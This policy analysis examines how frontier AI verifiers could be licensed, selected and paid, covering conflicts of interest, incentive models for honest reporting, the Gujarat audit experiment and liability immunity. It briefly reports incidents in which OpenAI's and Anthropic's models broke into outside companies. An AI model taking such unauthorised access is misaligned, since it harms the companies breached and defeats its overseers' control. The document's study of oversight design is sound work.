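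The report covered in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* recommends making independent oversight compulsory for developers. The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that failed to maintain enough independence or technical expertise. The report also recommends that the state consider assigning verifiers to developers itself.

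UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that California would set the standards for safety, security and transparency, and licensed verifiers would turn them into testing procedures. Under the FRONTIER Act, applicants propose their own measures, so a developer could hire the less demanding of two verifiers. A state standard would narrow the gap between verifiers and give officials something to judge a plan against. But the state would have to employ people who can write technical standards and revise them as models change, and Hadfield and Clark thought legislatures lacked that kind of expertise. California could reduce the work by drawing on national and international standards, as the report suggests.

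The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them, and members can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority, but he doesn't mention licensing in the statement CalMatters quotes.

### How many licensors and how many verifiers

A single licensing body can gather scarce technical staff in one place, and a weak applicant can't look for a more lenient office. But if that body is captured or incompetent, standards fall across the whole country. If several bodies issue licences and two disagree about an applicant, both learn that one of them may have made a mistake. The FRONTIER Act relies on the Under Secretary alone to license verifiers. Under Trahan's planned "floor" pre-emption, a state might be able to require its own licence as well, which would add a check but make verifiers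 prepare two applications. With so few specialists in the field, one licensor is probably better, provided that someone outside it reviews its decisions.

The government can safely revoke a verifier's licence only if the remaining verifiers can serve every developer. About five companies would probably count as very large developers. If each verifier can serve two of them, three verifiers are enough to cover all five, but if one loses its licence, the other two can serve only four. With four verifiers, the remaining three could still serve everyone. In general, if there are n verifiers and each can serve c clients, (n − 1) × c must be at least the number of developers.

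Without that spare capacity, revocation punishes the developer too. Section 5 gives a developer no grace period when its verifier loses its licence, so the developer could face fines of up to $1 million a day while it looks for another. An official who foresees this will hesitate to revoke a licence even when the verifier deserves it, and verifiers will know that. Congress could add a grace period and let the Under Secretary suspend a verifier from taking on new work. It could also limit licences to a fixed term, as California's early version did, so that clients would know in advance when they might need a replacement.

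Having more verifiers also has drawbacks. Four verifiers with room for eight clients would have to pay idle staff, unless they also did compliance audits for smaller developers. Each would have a smaller team and less experience of frontier models than either of two large organisations would. A designer should accept some of that waste, because the government has no control over a verifier if it can't revoke the verifier's licence.

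### Firms, individuals and subcontractors

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government reviews the qualifications of a verifier's staff but licenses the organisation. Licensing the organisation suits work that needs a team and gives it a reason to supervise its employees. But a lead assessor who signed a careless report could leave before the licence was revoked and do the same work at a rival. Licensing individuals would let the government bar that person without closing the firm. It would be hard to decide what to examine them on, though, because the field has no settled body of knowledge like accountancy's, and an exam on testing methods would soon be out of date. A compromise is to license the firm and also keep a register of the people allowed to sign its reports. The bill already requires a lead assessment partner, or an equivalent official, to sign each report and certify its accuracy,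 so the Under Secretary would know whom to put on the register.

Few organisations will have every skill an assessment needs. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues. The guidelines call for experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, and for a study of the incentives inside the company. Some of those fields lie outside catastrophic risk, but a verifier under the FRONTIER Act would still need specialists in biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons and computer security.

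Subcontracting lets a small verifier hire those specialists for the weeks it needs them, and the specialists need no licence of their own. But every verifier might hire the same specialist. If four licensed verifiers all relied on one biosecurity laboratory, they would provide only one opinion on biological weapons, and an error in its method would affect all their clients. The plans name subcontractors, so the Under Secretary could spot the overlap and ask for a second laboratory.

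### Inspecting the verifiers' work

A licensor that waits for a catastrophe will learn very little about verifiers. Suppose a badly supervised developer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. A careless verifier with two such clients would work for about 50 years, on average, before one occurred, and until then its record would look as clean as a careful verifier's. The Under Secretary can revoke a licence for inadequate mitigation before any catastrophe occurs, but only if someone looks for it.

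The bill allows the Under Secretary to check verifiers' work but does not require it. Verifiers must keep the materials behind each report for at least five years and show them to the Under Secretary on request. The Under Secretary can also order a new assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, and could have another verifier carry it out. The bill sets no schedule of inspections, whereas the PCAOB, which regulates US auditors of listed companies, inspects them regularly.

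Routine inspection takes staff time and exposes developers' secrets to more people. Verifiers may also learn to prepare tidy files for the inspectors. Repeating a sample of the tests would catch errors that those files conceal. Outsiders could also help check verifiers' work. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September that suggested companies give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. If two groups examined the same model and disagreed, the Under Secretary would know which assessment to inspect first.

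### The licensing office

All of this depends on an office for which the bill appropriates no money. The bill's only fee, which large developers pay, covers their own registration and leaves nothing for reviewing plans or inspecting verifiers. Congress could fund the office in a separate spending bill, but the 180-day deadline for the rules would apply either way.

An office without biologists or security engineers might approve plans after checking only that they include each required heading. Outsiders would have reason to suspect this if the office never rejects a plan, asks for changes or convenes the expert panels. Reading the plans would help them judge, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish them. The Under Secretary could publish them after removing details that would help a developer prepare for the tests.

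A shortage of staff could also delay the whole scheme, because very large developers have a year from the first licence to retain a verifier, and the bill sets no deadline for that licence. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the rules would be due on 28 August. If the first licence followed six months later, these developers would have until the end of February 2029 to retain a verifier, and the first report might not arrive until August 2029. An Under Secretary who licensed nobody could postpone the duty indefinitely. Licensing one small verifier too soon would also cause trouble, because the year would start for every very large developer even if the verifier had room for only one client. Congress could set a final date for the duty to begin and have government staff carry out the assessments if there weren't enough verifiers by then.

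The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term. The Secretary could therefore fill the post quickly, which matters because the rules are due in 180 days. But the Under Secretary might be dismissed for revoking the licence of a verifier popular with a favoured company. Senate confirmation would make the appointment more visible, but it wouldn't by itself protect against dismissal.

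The bill's main outside check is an annual report to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency. The GAO would count the licensed verifiers, compare their capacity with demand, look for barriers to new entrants, evaluate the verifiers' independence from the AI industry and recommend ways to strengthen it. Congress would learn of a shortage from these reports before revocation became impractical. However, the first report is due a year after enactment, which in the example is only days after the first licence. The bill also doesn't require the GAO to assess whether the verifiers' judgements are sound or whether the Under Secretary was right to license them. Congress could require the GAO to review a sample of approved plans each year, with help from outside specialists.

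## Deciding who selects and pays the verifier

A developer can influence even a licensed verifier by threatening to replace it or cut its pay. A law can remove either threat without removing the other. If the Under Secretary chose the verifier and the developer paid, the developer couldn't replace a strict verifier, but it could delay fees or dispute how much work was necessary. If the developer chose the verifier and a public fund paid, verifiers would still compete to please developers, because each contract would bring them money from the fund.

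### What the FRONTIER Act settles

The U.S. House of Representatives bill leaves the choice to the developer, which must "retain" a licensed verifier. The bill doesn't specify who pays, although retaining someone normally means paying them. It also sets no minimum term and no rule on dismissal, so a developer could respond to a harsh report by hiring a different verifier for the next one, although the Under Secretary would already have received the harsh one.

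The bill bans mutual financial interests and pay that depends on results only for the annual compliance auditor, not for verifiers, who have the harder judgement to make. Section 5 leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest and funding to the Under Secretary's regulations. Congress could easily extend both bans to verifiers.

The regulations could probably go further and require, for example, a three-year contract that a developer could end early only with the Under Secretary's consent. A rule that assigned a verifier to each developer would be easier to challenge in court, because Congress told the developer to retain the verifier. A levy to pay verifiers would need new legislation, since the registration fee in the bill can cover only the cost of registration. A smaller gap in the bill is that it doesn't specify who pays when the Under Secretary orders one licensed verifier to check another's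 findings.

### Six ways to pay

| Arrangement | Who can threaten the verifier's income | Who bears the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | The developer | The developer | Audits of listed companies |
| Regulator assigns, developer pays | Mainly the regulator | The developer, plus a small public office | State-owned companies in India |
| Levy funds a pool | Whoever runs the pool | All covered developers | The PCAOB's inspections of US auditors |
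| Government pays | Legislators and ministers | Taxpayers | UK AI Security Institute |
| Insurers pay | The insurer | Developers, through premiums | Early boiler inspection in Germany |
| Donors pay | The donors | The donors | METR |

The first arrangement, known as client-pays, is the easiest to set up because the government needs no fund and no staff to match verifiers with developers. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Illinois chose it for the audits that begin in 2028, which developers will commission themselves. Anthropic is using it too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company will bring in staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards, and will pay for the work directly because it is urgent. Anthropic added that in the long term the money should come from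 "pooled or government sources". Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom proposes licensing, which means a lenient verifier risks losing its license but doesn't stop a developer from switching to another verifier.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General appoints the private auditors of state-owned companies, and the companies pay them. This costs little more than having companies choose and pay their own auditors. For AI, the regulator would also have to set the verifier's fee. Otherwise, a developer could weaken an unwelcome verifier by refusing to pay for tests the verifier wanted to run.

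Paying verifiers from a pooled fund separates them from any single developer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, which the paper compares with the audit fees of large American companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would both choose and pay the assessors. The paper suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, provide the initial money. But a developer angered by a report could stop contributing to a voluntary fund. A compulsory levy, like the one US listed companies pay to support the PCAOB, prevents that. Whoever governs the fund can still punish a verifier, so developers should have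 no vote on assignments or fees.

Under government funding, verifiers are paid by a body with no shares in the developers, but legislators can cut the budget and a president can pressure the agency. Taxpayers also pay to check a risk that private companies create. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models with its own staff, receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical employees.

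Brundage and colleagues think insurers are natural buyers of honest audits because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, for example, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers, as Koivula and Tlaie recount. But an insurer bears a loss only up to the limit of the policy. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and an engineered pandemic does $10 trillion of damage, the insurer bears one ten-thousandth of the loss and has little reason to pay for tests that might prevent the rest. Insurers are better suited to paying for audits of smaller, more frequent harms.

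### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing both how verifiers are selected and how they are paid comes from audits of factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state already required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

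The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- Each plant received an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent technical colleges repeated a random sample of the readings, a procedure called back-checking.
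- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors' reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the solid matter in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were more truthful at plants they had been assigned than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

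Plants under the new rules also polluted less. At the end of the experiment, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical variation among plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for extreme violations. The regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

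### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors needed the regulator's approval to work, yet they produced false reports on a large scale when their clients hired them. That is a strong reason to doubt that a licence alone will keep a verifier honest. The evidence for any one remedy is weaker, because the experiment changed four things together. We can't tell from it what random assignment would have achieved without the fixed fee, the back-checks and the bonuses.

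Back-checks are the hardest part to copy. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get nearly the same number, so a regulator can treat a large gap as evidence of carelessness or fraud. But honest verifiers can disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. If the Under Secretary paid a bonus for agreement, each verifier would profit by guessing the other's conclusion. Bonuses would make more sense for tests with a countable result, such as how often attackers get past a filter that blocks requests for weapons advice.

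The fixed fee worked because every audit involved much the same measurements. An assessment of a frontier developer has no natural end, so a verifier on a fixed fee profits more if it does less work. The Under Secretary could instead approve a work plan and a budget for each developer before the assessment starts.

Random assignment is also much less effective with about five developers and three or four verifiers. They would all soon know each other, and a verifier might go easy on a developer it expected to be assigned again. Frequent reassignment also means verifiers spend more of their time learning how developers work. If that takes four months, it uses a third of a one-year assignment but only a ninth of a three-year one. Conflicts of interest could easily leave only one or two eligible verifiers for a given developer, which would leave little to randomise.

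### The arithmetic of dependence

The international code of ethics for accountants limits how much a firm can depend on one client. A firm that gets more than 15% of its total fees from one listed audit client for two years running must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues its opinion. After five such years, it must normally give up the client.

No verifier could meet that limit by assessing very large developers alone. There are only about five of them, and a verifier with five clients would get at least 20% of its income from the largest. To get below 15%, it would need at least seven clients, even if all paid the same fee.

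A verifier can lower each client's share of its income by earning money from other work. If it has k clients that each pay a fee F, its other income must exceed F/0.15 − kF to keep each client's share below 15%. The table uses an invented fee of $20 million a year.

| Very large developers served | Each client's share with no other income | Other income needed to reach 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $113 million |
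| 2 | 50% | $93 million |
| 5 | 20% | $33 million |
| 7 | 14% | None |

Under a strict limit on the share of revenue that can come from one client, a specialist with two clients would need $93 million a year from elsewhere. It could do compliance audits for smaller developers or test AI products for hospitals and banks, but that is a lot of extra work for an organisation with a few dozen experts. A large consultancy would easily meet the limit. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so a $20 million fee would be 0.03% of it. Yet the partner in charge of the assessment might owe most of a year's bonus to that client, and the firm might have other business with the developer to protect. For example, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude to large companies. The limit could therefore exclude specialists the size of METR and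 admit firms with larger commercial ties to the developer.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI might need a higher limit than the usual 10% or 15%. A higher limit would let more specialists work as verifiers, but it wouldn't make them less dependent on their clients. The accountants' five-year rule wouldn't help much either, because verifiers above the limit could switch clients and become just as dependent on the new ones.

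It would be better to pay every verifier from a levy and have the Under Secretary assign them. A verifier might still earn half its income from assessing one developer, but that developer couldn't cut off the money. Five assessments at $20 million each would cost $100 million a year. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in one quarter. At that rate, $20 million would be about 0.05% of a year's spending. The main danger is that verifiers would fear the Under Secretary, who would control both their licences and their income. Congress could reduce this danger by fixing each assignment at three years, barring renewal with the same developer, and giving control of the levy money to a separate board. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate.

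### How evaluators earn their money now

Donors pay for METR's work. On 14 August, METR reported on its *Updates* page that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC puts its contributions for all of 2024 at $13.6 million. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and people from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It took no payment from OpenAI this summer for investigating how the company's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

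The policy's one weakness is that developers give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they measure and sell the use of their models, and METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to give its verifier access to its systems for the assessment, but free tokens for the verifier's other research would be closer to a gift. The regulations should require verifiers to pay for those tokens or at least disclose their value.

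Other organisations have different rules about funding. Apollo Research states in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks clients for a fair market price, because it thinks evaluators should earn a living from their work as other professionals do. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, and it takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for audits, accepts money that METR would turn down. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, some of it from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its founder, Miles Brundage, sees those donors as insiders who want more accountability. He may be right,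 but employees usually own shares in their company, and a licensing office would have trouble telling which donors want accountability and which hope for a lenient verifier.

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to work depends on that developer even if it refuses payment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) openly describes this dependence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information. In return, METR let any of them leave the exercise silently before approving the use of their information, and it challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong case. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, and attributes the concessions partly to its need for good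 relations with the companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both of California's verifier laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that she hears the same from evaluators, who are careful because they want companies "to let us back in".

Terms are improving at Anthropic, which in October gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access like that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. Anthropic granted this access voluntarily, whereas the bill's right of access would be much harder to withdraw, although it would last only while the developer retained the verifier.

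The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, AVERI and five other organisations founded in December 2025, has published AEF-1, the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 bars payment that depends on results, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and lets evaluators choose their methods. The forum recommends it as a baseline for contracts with developers, which vary widely and are mostly secret. A small evaluator can cite AEF-1 when a developer proposes worse terms. However, the standard is voluntary, and disclosing that an evaluator depends on its client doesn't tell readers whether its report is honest.

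Brundage and colleagues want stricter rules that would require audit firms to avoid relying on any one client for a material part of their revenue, keep audits separate from consulting, and publish a register of their conflicts of interest. They don't choose among the alternatives to having clients pay because there is so little evidence about them, but they call for urgent research and for progress by the end of 2026.

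### Shares in AI companies

Many of the people best able to examine a frontier developer used to work for one and still own shares in it. If a lead assessor holds $2 million of shares in the developer and a harsh report would lower their value by 5%, signing the report would cost the assessor $100,000. An assessor with shares in a rival has the opposite incentive, because a harsh report might raise the value of those shares.

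Former employees of a private company may have to wait years for a chance to sell their shares, and excluding all of them could leave too few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They leave open how to treat indirect holdings, such as an index fund that includes a developer's parent company. Apollo Research is stricter in one respect, because it removes anyone with a relevant financial interest from the evaluation, whatever their role.

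The FRONTIER Act's ban for compliance auditors refers to the financial interest of "the third party", which most naturally means the firm, and doesn't mention shares held by the firm's employees. The regulations for verifiers should also cover employees and their households, and should include shares in rival developers. If a specialist can't sell their shares, the Under Secretary could allow them to do a narrow technical task under a lead assessor who owns no such shares.

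### Moving between verifiers and developers

Verifiers and developers recruit from the same small group. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* notes that its staff also include former Anthropic employees. The article reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. These ties don't show that METR is lenient, and experience at developers is part of what makes its staff useful. But an assessor may find it hard to write a damning report about former colleagues.

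The prospect of a future job is probably the stronger influence. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) describes a series of outside experts joining AI companies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, went to OpenAI. The newsletter compares the median pay of US professors in philosophy, political science and economics, $80,000 to $124,000, with an entry-level economist's job at Anthropic that pays nearly three times as much. METR tries to match the companies and advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes has still had trouble hiring enough researchers despite the new money.

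A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an auditor and its client. California's 12-month rule applies only to people who move from a client to an auditor. Brundage and colleagues want the rule to cover moves in both directions. They accept that a long wait might leave too few people to do audits, and suggest that a developer's recent employees could do specific technical work as subcontractors without leading the audit.

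The bill should ban developers from hiring anyone who led an assessment of them in the previous year, and fine those that do. A verifier based in California couldn't rely on a waiting period in its employment contracts, because the state generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from taking another job. Congress might instead disqualify a verifier from assessing a developer that had recently hired one of its senior staff, but a developer could then get rid of a strict verifier by hiring its lead assessor.

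## When strictness pays the verifier and when leniency does

A verifier that finds a serious weakness in a developer's safeguards may lose its client if it reports the weakness, or its licence if it leaves the weakness out and it surfaces later. A simple model, in which all the figures are illustrative, shows when each risk is larger.

### The cost of an honest report

Suppose a developer pays its verifier $20 million a year and would otherwise keep it for five years, so the client is worth $100 million. A harsh report about a weakness halves the chance of keeping the client, which costs the verifier $50 million on average. The licence is worth $300 million, the income from three such clients over the same period. If the verifier leaves the weakness out of its report, let q be the chance that the weakness comes to light and the Under Secretary revokes the licence because of it. The omission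 then costs the verifier q × $300 million on average, so it loses less money by staying silent if q is below one in six.

More generally, honesty pays when q > d × V / L, where q is the chance that staying silent loses the verifier its licence, d is the share of the client's value that a harsh report puts at risk, V is the value of the client, and L is the value of the licence. For a verifier with n equally valuable clients, the condition becomes q > d/n. If d is one half, q must exceed one in two for a verifier with one client, but only one in 14 for a verifier with seven. A harsh report can also alarm the verifier's other clients. If it raised the chance of two others leaving by 10 percentage points each, honesty would cost $70 million in the original example, and q would have to exceed 23%.

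If nobody checks the verifier's work, q is probably well below one in six. A badly supervised developer with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 5% chance over five years. If only a catastrophe could expose the weakness, silence would pay unless the licence were worth more than $1 billion, even if the Under Secretary were certain to revoke it afterwards. Smaller incidents could also expose the weakness, but they are easy to miss. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies. Anthropic discovered this only months later, when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

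The model also treats revocation as immediate. If the weakness surfaces halfway through the five years, the verifier has already earned half of the $300 million and can lose only the other half, so q would have to exceed one in three. But many assessors would report the weakness whatever the financial loss, because they took the job to prevent catastrophes. Money is more likely to sway them in borderline cases, where they can sincerely persuade themselves that softer wording is fair.

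### Assigned clients, back-checks and rivals

Each row of this table changes one element of the example. Only a catastrophe exposes the weakness, except where a second verifier rechecks the work. The verifier always loses its license once the weakness is exposed.

| Change | Cost of honesty | Honesty pays if q exceeds | Actual q | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | 17% | 5% | Silence |
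| The Under Secretary assigns clients for a fixed term | $2 million | 0.7% | 5% | Honesty |
| A second verifier rechecks every client once in five years | $50 million | 17% | 52% | Honesty |
| A rival is ready to take the client | $90 million | 30% | 5% | Silence |

When the Under Secretary assigns clients, a developer can't leave a strict verifier, so the only remaining cost of a harsh finding is the $2 million for the extra tests and arguments that follow. Even a small risk of exposure outweighs that cost.

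The row on rechecks assumes the second verifier would find the weakness half the time. With about five very large developers, the Under Secretary would need to order only one recheck a year. Rechecking one client in four during the five years would raise q to about 17%, right at the threshold. But a recheck deters verifiers from staying silent only if the Under Secretary acts on it, and the first verifier can always argue the two teams honestly disagreed. The second verifier may also hesitate to expose a competitor that will one day recheck its own work.

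A verifier that writes a harsh report is more likely to lose the client if a rival has spare staff. In this example, the chance rises from 50% to 90%. But the Under Secretary also needs a verifier with spare staff in order to revoke another's licence. Having officials assign clients avoids this conflict, because only officials can then move a developer to the verifier with spare staff.

A developer also has less reason to switch to a rival verifier if the rival is just as strict. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would already have the first verifier's harsh report, so a mild report on the same safeguards would attract attention. The developer benefits from switching mainly when the weakness is a matter of judgement and the rival can defend a more lenient assessment.

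### Paying verifiers to look

A verifier can also test so lightly that it never finds a weakness, and so never has to decide whether to report one. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled the choice of how thoroughly to test in a regulatory market of the kind Hadfield and Clark proposed. Private regulators choose between expensive testing, which can detect unsafe conduct, and cheap testing, which never does. AI companies observe the choice and then decide whether to be safe. Over time, both groups copy whichever strategies earn the most.

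The researchers compared two ways for a government to pay the regulators. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator but takes the money back from any regulator that misses unsafe conduct it should have caught.

Bounties for catching unsafe companies failed because companies behaved safely when they faced a good regulator, so the regulator had nobody to catch and earned nothing for its investment. Regulators went back to cheap testing, and the companies became unsafe again. With vigilant incentives, many regulators, but not all, invested in good testing.

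In the model, a vigilant incentive works only if the payment exceeds the extra cost of good testing. If that cost is $5 million a year and the government discovers every miss, a little over $5 million is enough. If the government discovers only half of the misses, a careless regulator keeps half the money on average, so the payment must exceed $10 million. The government therefore needs its own means of finding unsafe conduct.

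The FRONTIER Act is closer to the vigilant incentive, because a verifier earns its fee whatever it finds and loses its licence if it misses a problem. But Bova and colleagues don't model a company dismissing its regulator for being strict. They also simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies learning by imitation, whereas the bill would create perhaps four verifiers and five developers who know one another. Their model is better evidence against bounties than for any particular size of payment.

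### False alarms

Verifiers that don't fear losing a client have the opposite incentive, to report too much. Suppose the Under Secretary assigns clients and orders the rechecks in the table. Hiding a real weakness then costs the verifier an average of $156 million (52% of $300 million), while reporting a concern costs it $2 million. The verifier therefore gains on average by reporting any concern with more than about a 1 in 80 chance of being real.

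The bill adds to this pressure by letting a verifier keep its licence after safeguards fail only if it reported the failure and recommended adequate corrections. The safest report therefore lists every conceivable weakness and prescribes the most demanding remedy for each. The bill sets no penalty for unfounded concerns. American banks face similar incentives. The law punishes them for failing to report suspected money laundering and protects them from lawsuits over the reports they file, and they file millions every year.

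Some false alarms would occur even without this pressure. Tests that reliably measure what an assessor intends are notoriously hard to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). An unreliable test can make a safe model look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe.

Over-reporting can be worthwhile when the concerns, though unlikely to be real, are cheap to fix. Suppose a report lists 20 concerns, each with a 1 in 20 chance of being real, so that one is real on average. If each costs the developer $10 million to fix, fixing them all costs $200 million, which is worthwhile if leaving the real weakness in place would add $1 billion to the expected loss from a catastrophe. But if each fix delays a model at a cost of $100 million, the total is $2 billion, and fixing everything on the list does more harm than good.

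Long lists also waste officials' time. If the Under Secretary's staff can investigate only four of the 20 concerns and the verifier hasn't ranked them, they have a one in five chance of investigating the real one. The verifier's licence is safe either way, because it reported the weakness.

A better system would score verifiers on both missed weaknesses and false alarms. The verifier would state a probability that each concern is real. Once the truth was known, its penalty would be the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, with a real weakness counted as 1 and a false alarm as 0. The verifier would get the lowest average penalty by stating the probability it actually believes. For example, if it believes a concern has a 5% chance of being real, its average penalty is 0.0475 if it states 5% and 0.77 if it exaggerates to 90%.

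This formula, the Brier score, barely discourages verifiers from staying silent about unlikely dangers, since stating 0% gives an average penalty of 0.05. A logarithmic score would suit catastrophic risk better, because the penalty when a danger proves real grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero.

To calculate either score, someone must establish which concerns were real, and real weaknesses in frontier models will be too few to judge a verifier quickly. A government laboratory could prepare test systems, plant flaws in some and leave others sound, and ask each verifier to examine them. Luck would still affect the results: with ten flawed systems, a verifier that caught nine might be no better than one that caught seven. The Under Secretary should therefore use the scores to decide whom to inspect and who gets more work, rather than to revoke licences automatically.

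A verifier that never raises a false alarm can still slow development too much if the standard is too strict. Regulators in the model by Bova and colleagues catch only companies that skip precautions, but sometimes the risk is so low that society would gain from letting those companies move faster. Larger payments to regulators and very high detection rates made such excessive slowing more common in the model.

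### Immunity from lawsuits

Lawsuits could give verifiers another reason to be careful, but the U.S. House of Representatives bill almost eliminates them. If a catastrophic risk from a model materialises, nobody can sue the verifier for the loss under federal or state law if it held a licence when it assessed the model. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that the verifier caused by wilful misconduct. If a verifier deliberately hid a weakness that led to a cyberattack, and the attack destroyed $10 billion of data and equipment but injured nobody, the owners could recover nothing from the verifier.

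The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from the federal law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. To meet it, a verifier must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. Recklessness isn't enough, so a verifier that barely tested a model would probably be immune. It might lose that immunity if it tested the model thoroughly and hid the results.

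An injured person would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, which means showing that it is highly probable. Most civil claims need only be more likely true than not. The person also couldn't demand the verifier's documents until the verifier had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court had ruled on any request. Those documents would usually contain the proof that a verifier left out a weakness on purpose.

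The verifier also has a complete defence if it met its obligations under section 5 and followed the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines and recommendations. Section 5 forbids lying in a report, so a verifier that did so couldn't use this defence. But the defence would probably protect a verifier that ran every required test and no others, even if its staff knew of a better test. The safest way for a verifier to avoid lawsuits is therefore to use the methods the government has already thought of, although the purpose of licensing private verifiers is to get better methods than the government would devise.

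The immunity doesn't cover the annual compliance auditor, who needs no licence. The bill also doesn't clearly extend it to an unlicensed specialist that does part of an assessment. A subcontractor "shall stand in the place of" the verifier, but that phrase appears in a rule about obligations. METR could therefore face a lawsuit over work for which the verifier that hired it was immune. The immunity also covers only losses from a catastrophe, so a developer could still sue over a careless false alarm that delayed a product. Unless their contract limits such claims, the verifier faces more legal risk from a false alarm than from a missed danger.

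Without immunity, few firms with much to lose would enter the market. If a court held a verifier responsible for 1% of the damage from a $10 trillion pandemic, the verifier would owe $100 billion, and no firm would accept that risk for a $20 million fee. Freedman and Hadfield count major audit firms and cybersecurity companies among the organisations with relevant expertise, and those firms have the most to lose. Small evaluators can lose only what they own, but the cost of defending a lawsuit could still bankrupt them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field already lacks a viable business model.

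The argument against immunity is that it removes a reason for care. People sue after harm has occurred, which has a 5% chance in the model's example. Without back-checks, the threat of lawsuits would make honesty more profitable only if the verifier expected to pay more than $700 million in damages if harm occurred, on top of losing its $300 million licence. Immunity hardly changes a small evaluator's incentives, because it couldn't pay that much. But immunity removes a real deterrent for large consultancies, which could pay and which most need immunity before they will enter the market.

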